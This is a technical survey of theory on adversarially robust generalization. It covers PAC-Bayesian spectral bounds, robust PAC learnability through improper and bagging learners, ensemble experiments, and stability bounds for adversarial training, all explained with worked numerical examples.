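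The PAC-Bayesian framework, which goes back to McAllester in 1999, bounds the error of a randomized classifier. Before seeing any data, the theorist picks a probability distribution $P$ over the weights, called the prior. After training, the theorist picks a second distribution $Q$, the posterior, usually the trained weights $w$ plus random noise $u$. The classifier draws its weights from $Q$. In the version that Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, start from, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample,

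$$\mathbb{E}_u[L(f_{w+u})] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_u[\hat L(f_{w+u})] + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\big)}{n-1}},$$

where $L$ is the true error, $\hat L$ is the training error, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far training has moved the distribution. With 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 0.05 when the divergence is zero, and it stays below 1 only while the divergence is under about 6,200.

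If the prior is centred at zero, the posterior is centred at the network's weights $w$, and both have independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight, the divergence between them is $\|w\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Doubling $\sigma$ divides the divergence by four. The bound is therefore tighter for networks whose predictions stay the same when a lot of noise is added to their weights.

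Neyshabur and colleagues turned this into a bound for a single, non-random network. The noise must be small enough that, with probability at least one half, it changes every output by less than a quarter of a chosen margin $\gamma$. The true error of $f_w$ is then at most the share of training examples with margin below $\gamma$, plus a term like the one above. How much noise a network tolerates depends on the spectral norms of its layers. The spectral norm $\|W_j\|_2$ is the largest factor by which layer $j$ can stretch an input.

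Under attack, changing the weights also changes the point the attacker picks. Farnia and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 by assuming that the gradient of the loss is at least $\kappa$ everywhere, which leads to the same blow-up as in the FGSM surrogate. Their bound also holds for one named attack at a time. Xiao, Sun and Luo removed the assumption with an argument close to the intermediate adversarial example. If the noise changes the margin at every input $x$ by at most $A\|x\|$, then it changes the worst margin in the perturbation set by at most $A(\|x\| + \epsilon)$. For an $\ell_2$ attack this leads to

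$$\tilde R(f_w) - \hat R_\gamma(f_w) \le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2\, l^2 h \ln(lh)\,\Phi(w) + \ln\frac{l n}{\delta}}{\gamma^2 n}}\right), \qquad \Phi(w) = \prod_{j=1}^l \|W_j\|_2^2 \,\sum_{j=1}^l \frac{\|W_j\|_F^2}{\|W_j\|_2^2},$$

where $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of training examples that the attacker can push below margin $\gamma$. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives back the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues for ordinary training.

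The spectral complexity $\Phi$ can be far smaller than a product of Frobenius norms. For example, if a network has 16 layers, and each layer preserves the length of inputs in 100 directions and maps the rest to zero, then each layer has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10. The product of the Frobenius norms is $10^{16}$, while $\sqrt{\Phi}$ is 40.

Xiao, Sun and Luo conclude that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds came from the mathematics and don't explain why robust generalization is poor. They suggest that the weights explain it, because $\Phi$ was much larger in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. Their first conclusion is convincing as a statement about the proofs. But the two upper bounds could be equal while the true gaps differ, so the theorem can't show that the attack itself adds nothing to the gap.

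### Correlated weights

The noise in these proofs is independent across weights. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) allow it to be correlated and derive a robust bound that contains the correlation matrix of the noise in each layer. The bound gets worse when the determinant of this matrix falls or when its rows and columns become more strongly correlated. They therefore argue that training should reduce the correlations, and add a penalty to the training loss to do so.

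The theorem supports the penalty less than it seems to. In a PAC-Bayes proof the theorist chooses the noise, and can choose independent noise for any network. Independent noise gives the largest possible determinant and the smallest possible correlation norms, so correlated noise never gives a tighter bound in this theorem. Jin and colleagues tie the correlations to the network by estimating them from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, but the proof does not require this. The penalty in their experiments also relies on several approximations to the theorem. It uses only the correlations between the activations that feed a layer, and only for the last layer.

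The penalty shrank the gap. The table shows errors for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Strength of penalty | Robust training error (%) | Robust test error (%) | Gap (points) | Test error under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.67 | 47.23 | 9.56 | 52.9 |
| 0.05 | 38.01 | 46.18 | 8.17 | 51.5 |
| 0.1 | 38.50 | 44.89 | 6.39 | 51.7 |
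| 0.2 | 39.73 | 45.41 | 5.68 | 52.2 |
| 0.3 | 40.64 | 45.76 | 5.12 | 53.5 |
| 0.4 | 41.59 | 47.08 | 5.49 | 53.3 |

The baseline gap is small because the network fits its attacked training images poorly, which suggests that the checkpoint was early-stopped. Raising the penalty strength from 0 to 0.3 cuts the gap by 4.4 points. A worse fit to the training images accounts for 3 points and better test error for 1.5. The network with the smallest gap does worse under AutoAttack than the network with no penalty. Test error under PGD is lowest at a strength of 0.1, where the gap is 1.3 points above its minimum.

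### The norm bound on 88 VGG networks

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the quantities in their bound vary with the gap. They trained 88 VGG networks, which are plain stacks of 11 to 19 layers, on 10,000 to 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Some networks had ordinary training and others had adversarial training with 20-step PGD at 8/255. For each network, they divided the product of the layers' Frobenius norms by the margin, because a network can double its margins by doubling the weights in its last layer. They used the fifth-percentile margin over the training images, or over the attacked training images for adversarially trained networks.

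Adversarially trained networks had larger norm products than ordinary ones at every depth and on both data sets. Their margins were only modestly smaller, so nearly all of the difference in the ratio came from the weights. Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small weights can't fit the attacked training images, so training moves towards large weights that generalize badly. They present this as a hypothesis that larger experiments would need to test.

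Xiao and colleagues next tried to explain the gaps of the 19-layer network described earlier. Its gap on clean images was wider after adversarial training than after ordinary training, which is consistent with its larger weights. After adversarial training, the gap was even wider on attacked images. The weights are the same for clean and attacked images, so they attribute this difference to the other factors in the bound, which grow with $\epsilon$.

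This second explanation does not work numerically. Xiao and colleagues take the clean factors from the bound of Golowich and colleagues, which does not depend on width, and the robust factors from their own bound, which does. The ratio of the two is more than 5,000 for CIFAR-sized images, but almost none of it comes from the attack, since using the same bound for both gives a ratio of 1.03. The measured gaps differ by a factor of 2.2. A larger margin on clean images could account for some of that difference, but Xiao and colleagues use the same norm-to-margin ratio for both gaps.

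Weight decay gives a more direct test because it changes the norms on purpose. The 16- and 19-layer networks had smaller norm products and smaller robust gaps with it than without it. Xiao and colleagues then raised the weight decay on the 16-layer network from $10^{-3}$, twice the value they had found best for robust accuracy, to $9 \times 10^{-3}$. The gap narrowed and the training error rose. From $6 \times 10^{-3}$ upward, the margin was negative, so the attack succeeded on more than 5% of the training images. At $9 \times 10^{-3}$, the error was 90% on both training and test images, the same as guessing among ten classes, so there was no gap. The smallest norm figure in this sweep was $6.0 \times 10^{12}$, still about three times that of an ordinarily trained network.

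Xiao and colleagues note that the bounds exceed $10^9$ for every VGG network on CIFAR-10, while the gap can't exceed 1. Even if every other factor in the bound were 1, a norm product of $6 \times 10^{12}$ would require about $4 \times 10^{25}$ training images to bring the bound below 1. A sharper proof would not help much, since the norm product is also in the lower bound. Xiao, Sun and Luo cite a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound from 2023 by Mustafa and colleagues, but it applies to networks with random weights.

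A vacuous bound still implies that the gap goes to zero as the sample grows if the norms and margin stay fixed. It can also rule out explanations, as when the robust and standard bounds differ by only a few percent. It also includes a quantity that might rise and fall with the gap, even though the bound itself is far too large. Whether it does is an empirical question. Comparing networks that have large norms and large gaps with networks that have small norms and small gaps is weak evidence, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

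### Which measures predict the gap?

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared over 40 candidate measures, some from theoretical bounds and some from experiments. They tested them on more than 10,000 convolutional networks, using ordinary training and systematically varying the usual settings. They found promising measures as well as surprising failures.

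Averaging over many networks can hide the fact that a measure works for one kind of change and fails for another. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) therefore compared pairs of networks to check whether each measure changes in the same direction as the generalization error. ("Robust" in this title means reliable across training settings, not resistant to attacks.) The study covered 24 measures and more than 1.6 million pairs. Every measure predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one kind of change.

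Most measures correctly predicted the effect of changing the size of the training set. Norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate. No measure reliably predicted the effects of changing width and depth, though some PAC-Bayes measures were correct in a large fraction of the settings.

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) applied the large-scale approach to adversarial training to test whether proposed links between a measure and the robust gap hold in diverse settings. The measures they tested include margin, which is how clearly a network separates the right label from the others, smoothness, which is how fast its output changes with the input, and flatness, which is how much the loss changes with the weights.

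The published VGG results allow a similar rough check of the norm measure, which again fails when depth changes. On CIFAR-10, the norm product was around $10^9$ to $10^{10}$ for the 11-layer networks and $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ for the 19-layer ones, at least a thousandfold increase, yet the largest gaps were roughly 60 to 70 points at both depths. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks naturally have larger norms and compare only networks of the same architecture.

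The bound's scaling with training set size fits the clean gap better than the robust gap. For the 16-layer network on CIFAR-100, going from 10,000 to 50,000 training images raised clean test accuracy after ordinary training from 26% to 63%. The networks fitted at least 95% of their training images, so the clean gap fell from about 74 to 37 points. A bound proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ falls by a factor of 2.2 over that range if the norms and margin don't change, which is close to the actual halving. After adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images rose only from 12% to 19%, and the robust gap fell from about 88 to 81 points. The bound could match that smaller drop only if the ratio of norms to margin roughly doubled as the training set grew.

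## Can a class be learned robustly when fitting the training data robustly fails?

The bounds so far compare robust training risk with robust risk for every classifier in a class at once, and for deep networks they are far too large to be useful. The proofs may be loose, or uniform convergence may be false for the robust loss, in which case a learner could fit every training example robustly and still fail on new ones. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this happens even for some of the simplest classes. They also proved that a learner can still succeed on those classes if it may output a classifier outside the class. Two proofs from 2026 show that such a learner needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

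### PAC learning

Learning theorists pose these questions in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, and *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) sets out the robust version. Given a target error $\eta$ and a failure probability $\delta$, a learner succeeds on a class $F$ if some number of examples is enough for it to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier that meets the target. That number may depend on $\eta$ and $\delta$ but not on the data distribution.

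In the realizable case, some classifier in $F$ has zero error, and the learner's error must be at most $\eta$. The agnostic case drops that assumption and requires the learner's error to be within $\eta$ of that of the best classifier in $F$. Robust PAC learning replaces error with robust error in both cases. A proper learner must output a member of $F$, while an improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote of members of $F$.

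Without an attacker, a class can be learned if and only if its VC dimension $V$ is finite. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the member with the lowest training error, learns any such class. The best learners need on the order of $(V + \log(1/\delta))/\eta$ examples in the realizable case and $(V + \log(1/\delta))/\eta^2$ in the agnostic one. For $V = 10$ and $\eta = 1\%$, that is roughly 1,000 and 100,000 examples, ignoring constants and $\delta$.

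Robust ERM would work as well as ordinary ERM if the attack did not change the VC dimension, as is the case for halfspaces. The VC dimension of the robust losses determines whether it works. This is the size of the largest set of labeled examples on which the class can produce every pattern of robustly right and robustly wrong. If it is finite, robust ERM succeeds with a sample size proportional to it.

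### Two inputs and four classifiers

Montasser and colleagues built a class where the two VC dimensions differ. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two inputs with true label $+$ whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be two further points in the perturbation set of $x_1$, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ two further points in that of $x_2$. The class has four classifiers, which output $+$ everywhere except at the points listed.

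| Classifier | Points where it answers $-$ | Under attack on $x_1$ | Under attack on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_{00}$ | none | right | right |
| $h_{10}$ | $a_1$ | wrong | right |
| $h_{01}$ | $a_2$ | right | wrong |
| $h_{11}$ | $b_1$ and $b_2$ | wrong | wrong |

The VC dimension of this class is 1. To label two points in all four ways, the class would need a classifier that labels both $-$. Only $h_{11}$ labels two points $-$, namely $b_1$ and $b_2$, and every other classifier labels both of them $+$, so no classifier gives them different labels. The robust losses, however, take all four patterns on $x_1$ and $x_2$ (last two columns), so their VC dimension is at least 2.

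The same construction works for any number of inputs. With ten inputs there are 1,024 classifiers, one for each pattern of right and wrong, and no two share a bad point. The VC dimension of the classifiers is still 1, but that of their robust losses is at least 10. The perturbation sets can be ordinary balls, but the classifiers are strange because they make mistakes at isolated points, which a halfspace cannot do.

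### Why no proper learner succeeds

Montasser and colleagues turned this into a failure of learning. Suppose the learner sees $n$ examples. Their construction uses $3n$ inputs with non-overlapping perturbation sets, all with true label $+$, and keeps only the classifiers that have bad points in exactly $n$ of the sets. The data distribution is uniform over $2n$ of the inputs, and the learner does not know which $2n$. One classifier has all its bad points in the perturbation sets of the other $n$ inputs, so its robust risk is zero and the problem is realizable.

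The learner sees at most $n$ different inputs, so at least $2n$ are unseen, and it cannot tell from the data which of these belong to the distribution. Robust ERM returns a classifier with no bad points near the training inputs, so all $n$ of its bad sets are around unseen inputs. On average, at least half of those $n$ inputs belong to the distribution. Since the distribution covers $2n$ inputs, the average robust risk is at least $(n/2)/(2n) = 25\%$.

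Robust training error is zero here, so the robust generalization gap averages at least 25 percentage points. Standard error is zero on both training and new data, because every classifier in the class answers $+$ on every unperturbed input. A smaller training loss, a better optimizer or any other rule for choosing a member of the class would not help, since every member has $n$ bad sets. Any proper learner has a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 for at least one choice of the $2n$ inputs.

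This class depends on $n$, so a large enough sample would be enough to learn it robustly. Montasser and colleagues removed this limitation by combining the classes for all values of $n$ into one, in which each classifier mislabels the inputs that belong to the other classes. The combined class has VC dimension at most 1, and no proper learner can learn it robustly, however many examples it gets.

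An improper learner can robustly learn the class built for a fixed $n$ by always predicting $+$, which no member of the class does.

### The improper learner of 2019

In the realizable case, Montasser and colleagues' general improper learner runs robust ERM on every subset of the training data of a certain size, proportional to $V$. It then combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which repeatedly puts more weight on the points that the chosen classifiers still get wrong and adds a classifier that does well under the new weights. The process stops when the majority vote is right at every point of every training example's perturbation set. The final vote depends on only a few of the training examples, so it can't overfit the rest by much.

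The number of classifiers in the vote depends on the dual VC dimension, $V^*$, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. It is the largest number of classifiers on which the inputs produce every possible pattern of outputs. For two classifiers, this requires one input where both output $+$, one where both output $-$, and one for each way of disagreeing. In the four-classifier class, no two classifiers output $-$ on the same input, so $V^* = 1$. For halfspaces, $V^*$ is about the same as $V$. In general, it can be as large as $2^{V+1} - 1$.

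The 2019 learner needs on the order of $V V^*/\eta$ examples, up to logarithms, which can be exponential in the VC dimension $V$. It also calls robust ERM about $n^V$ times, or $10^{30}$ times when $V = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$. Montasser and colleagues suggested that practitioners consider improper methods such as bagging and asked whether a better analysis could make the number of examples linear in $V$.

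### Voting over robust ERMs

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, answered this with a much simpler algorithm. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is a method from the 1990s that trains the same learner on many resampled copies of the data and combines the results by voting. Montasser's version repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random number $t$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$.
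2. Draw $t$ examples, with replacement, from the first $t$ training examples.
3. Run robust ERM on the draw.

The algorithm outputs the majority vote after a number of runs of order $V^* + \log(1/\delta)$. In the realizable case, the vote's robust risk is of order $(V + \log(1/\delta))/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any perturbation sets.

In the four-classifier class, $h_{10}$, $h_{01}$ and $h_{11}$ have robust errors of 50%, 50% and 100% on the two inputs, but their majority vote has no robust error. At each of the four bad points, only one of the three predicts $-$, so the vote predicts $+$ everywhere. Voting helps because an attacker who could fool each classifier with a different point now needs a single point that fools at least two of them.

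The larger class behaves the same way. With $n = 10$, at least 184,756 classifiers fit any ten examples robustly. If robust ERM breaks ties at random, three runs will return three different classifiers except about once in 60,000 tries. Each classifier has an average robust risk of at least 25%, but the majority vote of three different ones has zero robust risk. If robust ERM always breaks ties the same way, three runs on the same data will return the same classifier, which is why bagging also varies the data.

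Montasser's proof makes this precise by changing the order of two operations. Let $\hat f_S$ be the robust ERM trained on a random sample $S$. The average robust risk of a single run is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\max_{z \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}\{\hat f_S(z) \ne y\}\Big],$$

which need not shrink as $n$ grows. Moving the maximum outside the average over samples gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z \in B(x)} \Pr_S\{\hat f_S(z) \ne y\}\Big],$$

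which is of order $V/n$, up to a logarithm that a sharper argument removes. In the second expression the attacker has to choose $z$ before learning which sample the learner drew. That turns the attack into a fixed rule that replaces each $x$ by one point $z$. Applying a fixed rule to the inputs cannot raise the VC dimension, and robust ERM fits the replaced training points, so the problem becomes ordinary learning of a class with VC dimension at most $V$. A majority vote fails on $x$ only if half of the classifiers are wrong at the same $z$, and this can happen for at most twice the share of inputs that the second expression gives.

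### How many runs the vote needs

Without an attacker, a majority vote of three ERMs is enough for an optimal learner. Montasser proved that robust learning can require many more calls to ERM. For every VC dimension $V$, there are classes with dual VC dimension $V^* = 2^{V+1} - 1$ on which any learner that makes fewer than $V^*$ calls to robust ERM can have robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. For $V = 10$, $V^*$ is 2,047.

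In the proof, the learner does not know the class and can study it only through the classifiers that robust ERM returns. If there are fewer than $V^*$ of these classifiers, there are two perturbed points with opposite true labels such that each classifier gives the same answer on both. No combination of the classifiers can distinguish the two points, so even an improper learner has to guess. A learner that knows more about its class might need fewer calls to robust ERM.

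### At most 60 errors per unit of VC dimension

A month later, Steve Hanneke and Amirreza Shaeiri published an independent proof in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. Their algorithm, binomial bagging, runs robust ERM on each of the $2^n$ subsets of the training examples and takes the majority vote. Each subset gets one vote, which corresponds to keeping each example independently with probability 1/2.

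Take $n$ examples that some classifier in the class fits robustly. For each example $i$, remove it, take the vote over all subsets of the other $n-1$ examples, and check whether the attacker can fool this vote on example $i$. Let $q$ be the number of examples on which the attacker succeeds, and for each of them fix one perturbed point $z_i$ where the vote is wrong. The claim is that $q$ is at most $60V$.

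Half of all $2^n$ subsets leave out example $i$, and when the vote fails at $z_i$, at least half of those produce a classifier that is wrong there. So at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that is wrong at each $z_i$, and the average classifier is wrong at $q/4$ or more of the $q$ points. Since no classifier can be wrong at more than $q$ points, at least 1/16 of the subsets must produce one that is wrong at $q/5$ or more of them. If the share were smaller, the average could not reach $q/4$.

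But any particular set of mistakes is rare. A subset that contains example $i$ produces a classifier that is right everywhere in the perturbation set of $x_i$, including at $z_i$. A subset whose classifier is wrong at a given set of $r$ points must therefore omit all $r$ corresponding examples, which only a fraction $2^{-r}$ of subsets do. Since $r \ge q/5$, each set of mistakes comes from at most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of the subsets.

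There are also few patterns. The points $z_1, \dots, z_q$ are fixed, and a class of VC dimension $V$ can produce at most $(eq/V)^V$ patterns of answers on $q$ fixed points when $q \ge V$. This is Sauer's lemma, a standard result. Together, these patterns have to account for at least 1/16 of all subsets, so

$$\frac{1}{16} \le \Big(\frac{eq}{V}\Big)^V 2^{-q/5}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 2^{q/5} \le 16\Big(\frac{eq}{V}\Big)^V.$$

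At $q = 60V$ the left side is $4096^V$ and the right side is about $16 \cdot 163^V$, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger $q$, because the left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side grows more slowly. Hence $q \le 60V$.

The argument fails for a single robust ERM because the attacker can choose $z_i$ after seeing the classifier. The points then differ from one classifier to the next, so Sauer's lemma no longer limits the number of patterns. In the class with ten inputs, the robust losses produce all 1,024 patterns even though the class has VC dimension 1.

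If the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, the left-out example can be treated as a new draw, so the vote's expected robust risk with $n$ training examples is at most $60V/(n+1)$. To get a high-probability guarantee, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply bagging to each initial stretch of the data, from the first quarter up to all but the last example, and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

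The constant matters in practice. For a class with $V = 1$ and 50,000 examples, the bound on the expected robust risk is 0.12%. For halfspaces on CIFAR-sized inputs, $V$ is 3,073 and the bound is 3.7, which is uninformative because the risk can't exceed 1. Getting the bound below 10% would take about 1.8 million examples. The proof is designed to be simple, and the true constant may be much smaller.

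### When no classifier in the class is perfect

A majority vote can be wrong up to twice as often as its average member. That does no harm if the members' error is close to zero, but if the best classifier in the class has a robust error of 30%, the same argument allows the vote 60%. In the agnostic case, Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the share of classifiers that vote for each label instead of rounding it at one half. They compute these shares from the first two thirds of the data and use the last third to choose the cut-off with the lowest robust error. If $R^*$ is the lowest robust risk in the class, the result has a robust risk of at most

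$$R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(V + \log(1/\delta))}{n}} + \frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. When $R^*$ is zero this gives the realizable rate, and when it is not, the excess shrinks like $\sqrt{V/n}$. Ordinary learning is the special case in which each perturbation set contains only $x$, so the known lower bounds for ordinary learning apply, and no learner can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

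Montasser also covers the agnostic case, using a reduction from the 2019 paper, but the bound has an extra factor of $\log^2 n$ next to $V$, which makes its excess risk about 11 times larger at 50,000 examples. In the realizable case, Montasser's algorithm takes less computation than Hanneke and Shaeiri's because it needs only on the order of $V^*$ robust ERM runs in total. Hanneke and Shaeiri can replace the $2^n$ subsets with a random selection, but their algorithm then needs at least on the order of $V^*$ runs for each initial stretch of the data, and 50,000 examples have about 37,500 such stretches.

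Their method also shows when a proper learner can work. The projection number of a class is the smallest $k \ge 2$ such that, for any collection of classifiers in the class, some member of the class agrees with the collection's majority at every input where fewer than a $1/k$ share of the collection disagrees with that majority. If $k$ is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of $(kV\log k + \log(1/\delta))/\eta$ examples, even under attack. The class on which proper learners failed at $n = 10$ has 30,045,015 members. At every input at most one of them outputs a label other than $+$, yet no member outputs $+$ everywhere, so $k$ is at least 30 million.

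### Why the Gaussian lower bound still holds

These theorems are consistent with the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where an attack raises the number of examples needed from one to the order of $\sqrt d$. The theorems compare the hardest distribution for robust learning with the hardest one for ordinary learning, and an attack can make an easy distribution harder without reaching that worst case. The best classifier in the Gaussian model is a halfspace, so the worst case depends on the VC dimension of halfspaces, which is $d+1$. At $d = 3072$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the attack raises the number of examples needed from 1 to about 55, well below the worst case of 3,073.

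Montasser and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that learning a specific distribution is harder to characterize, and that empirical risk minimization (ERM) is not always the best method for it, even without an attacker.

Voting can't reduce the $\sqrt d$ either, because the Gaussian lower bound covers improper learners too.

This leaves two explanations for a 50-point gap on CIFAR-10. In the Gaussian model, the sample is too small for any learner to be robust. In the class of Montasser and colleagues, the sample is large enough, but a learner fails if it must choose a single classifier from the class. Voting would help only in the second case, and the theorems don't establish which case applies to neural networks. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper and improper robust learning differ for any realistic class of networks.

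### Exact fitting, many runs and arbitrary perturbation sets

The proofs assume exact robust ERM. In the counting argument, a classifier trained on an example must correctly classify every point in that example's perturbation set. Adversarial training makes the network correct only at the points its attack finds. The VGG-19 network with 0.02% robust training error comes close to meeting the proofs' assumption, at least when measured with 20-step PGD. An early-stopped network that misclassifies many of its attacked training images belongs to the agnostic case.

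Network size is a bigger obstacle. If a network class can fit any labels on the 50,000 training images, its VC dimension is at least 50,000, so $V/n$ is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous. The theorems also cover only binary labels, although Montasser and colleagues extended their 2019 result to more than two by replacing the VC dimension with a related quantity. The learner must also know the perturbation sets in advance.

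The guarantee holds for any perturbation sets, including ones designed to make learning difficult, and robust ERM may do better on natural ones. If no perturbation set has more than $K$ points, the VC dimension of the robust losses is at most of order $V\log K$, so a single robust ERM does learn the class. The failure above needed a growing number of bad points in each set, 512 for ten inputs. A 32×32 8-bit colour image with a budget of 8 has at most $17^{3072}$ perturbed versions, so $\log_2 K$ is about 12,600. Robust ERM therefore learns the class on such images given enough examples, but the bound allows it to need thousands of times more than voting.

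Another approach is to compare the learner with a slightly weaker benchmark. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) let the attacker move inputs by a distance $r$, but compare the learner with the best classifier when the attacker can move them by $(1+\gamma)r$. Their learner runs robust ERM once, at the larger distance. It then labels each point with the classifier's majority answer over a small ball around that point. In the four-classifier class this removes every error, because the misclassified points are isolated and the classifier is correct on the rest of the ball.

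Proper learning can fail even with this slack, so the smoothing step is necessary. The number of examples grows linearly with $V$, the input dimension and $\log(1/\gamma)$. For CIFAR-sized inputs and $\gamma = 0.1$, the last two terms multiply the bound by about 7,000. The bounds in the voting theorems don't include this factor.

### Ensembles of neural networks

Nobody seems to have tested bagged adversarial training on neural networks yet. Hanneke and Shaeiri list as an open question whether bagging approximate robust ERMs can improve robust generalization or reduce robust overfitting. Experiments with other kinds of ensembles provide some indirect evidence.

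The most informative experiment, from *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), used eight small ResNet-20s that were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_2$ attack and differed only in their random seeds. Each had a robust accuracy of about 62%. The ensemble answers each query with one network picked at random, and its robust accuracy was less than 3 points higher than that of a single network.

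This ensemble's robust error is the quantity in Montasser's proof, although the ensemble does not take a majority vote. It is the share of classifiers that are wrong at the worst single point, averaged over the inputs. If no attacked image had fooled more than one of the eight networks, this error could not have exceeded 1/8, or 12.5%, but it was above 35%. The networks must therefore have made many of their mistakes at the same points, unlike the classifiers in the four-classifier class.

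Networks that differ more may gain more from voting. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reports a robust accuracy of 57.32% for a majority vote of three networks, one trained with plain PGD training, one with TRADES and one with a related method called MART. Voting beat the individual networks only when their loss surfaces were different enough. The paper also introduces new attacks, because a vote is hard to attack and a weak attack would have overstated its robustness.

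*Strength in Numbers* (2018) found that, with adversarial training, ensembles were more robust than single networks with the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. In *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues chose the members of an ensemble to maximize its margin, and it outperformed both earlier ensembles and large single networks. Boosting is closer to the 2019 learner than to bagging because it trains the networks one after another.

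Bagging would make the networks differ by training them on different data, but each would have fewer images. Binomial bagging would leave each network about 25,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and a full-size bootstrap sample contains about 31,600 different ones. In the theorems, this reduction changes the bounds only by a constant factor. In the experiments of Schmidt and colleagues, robust accuracy fell considerably when the training set shrank, so voting would have to make up for the lower accuracy of the individual networks before it improved on a single network trained on all the images.

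## How does the stability of the training algorithm bound the gap?

The voting theorems allow robust ERM to return any member of the class that fits the sample. Adversarial training runs stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on attacked images, and it may never reach the members that generalize badly. Stability analysis measures how much the output of this procedure changes when one training example is replaced. It can give a bound even where uniform convergence fails, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out.

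### From one replaced example to the gap

Let $A(S)$ be the classifier that algorithm $A$ produces from sample $S$. The algorithm is $\rho$-uniformly stable if, for every example $z$ and every two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example,

$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\tilde\ell(A(S), z) - \tilde\ell(A(S'), z)\big] \le \rho,$$

where the average is over the algorithm's own random choices.

A short argument shows that the expected gap is at most $\rho$. Draw training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and fresh examples $z'_1, \dots, z'_n$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample with $z_i$ replaced by $z'_i$. The classifier $A(S)$ has never seen $z'_i$, so its average loss there is the robust risk. The classifier $A(S^{(i)})$ was trained on $z'_i$, so its average loss there equals the expected training loss. Therefore

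$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde R(A(S)) - \tilde R_n(A(S))\big] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde\ell(A(S), z'_i) - \tilde\ell(A(S^{(i)}), z'_i)\big] \le \rho.$$

The function class does not appear in the bound. Stability does not guarantee a good classifier, since an algorithm that ignores its data has $\rho = 0$ and no gap, however bad its classifier is.

### Gradient descent on a smooth loss

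Hardt, Recht and Singer gave the standard argument for SGD in 2016. They run SGD on $S$ and $S'$ with the same random choices and track the distance between the two sets of weights. We assume here that the loss is convex in the weights, changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the weights, and is $\beta$-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit change in the weights.

When both runs pick the same example, a step of size $\alpha \le 1/\beta$ cannot push them apart. They pick different examples with probability $1/n$, and each run then moves by at most $\alpha L$, so the distance grows by at most $2\alpha L$. After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $2\alpha L T/n$, and the expected gap is at most

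$$\frac{2\alpha L^2 T}{n}.$$

Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs in batches of 128 takes about 78,000 steps. With $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound is 0.03.

### A kink in one dimension

The argument fails under attack because the maximum over the perturbation set puts kinks in the loss. Take a model with a single weight $\theta$ that predicts $\theta x$, a training example with $x = 1$ and target 1, and an attacker who can move $x$ anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The clean loss $(\theta - 1)^2$ is smooth. The robust loss is

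$$\big(|\theta - 1| + 0.5\,|\theta|\big)^2.$$

The attacker does the most harm at $x = 0.5$ when $\theta$ is just below 1, and at $x = 1.5$ when $\theta$ is just above 1. The gradient therefore jumps from $-0.5$ to $1.5$ at $\theta = 1$, where the robust loss is lowest. It also jumps at $\theta = 0$.

Two runs start at 0.99 and 1.01, and each takes one step of size 0.1 on this example. On the clean loss they move to 0.992 and 1.008, so the distance between them shrinks from 0.020 to 0.016. On the robust loss they swap order, moving to about 1.04 and 0.86, and the distance grows to 0.185. Both runs used the same example, so more data would not prevent this growth.

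### The bounds of 2021 and 2022

In 2021, Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, applied a known result for convex losses with arbitrary kinks. The expected distance between the two runs is then at most of order

$$\alpha L\sqrt{T} + \frac{\alpha L T}{n}.$$

The first term does not shrink with $n$. It also does not contain the attack radius $\epsilon$, so it stays the same when the attack becomes negligible.

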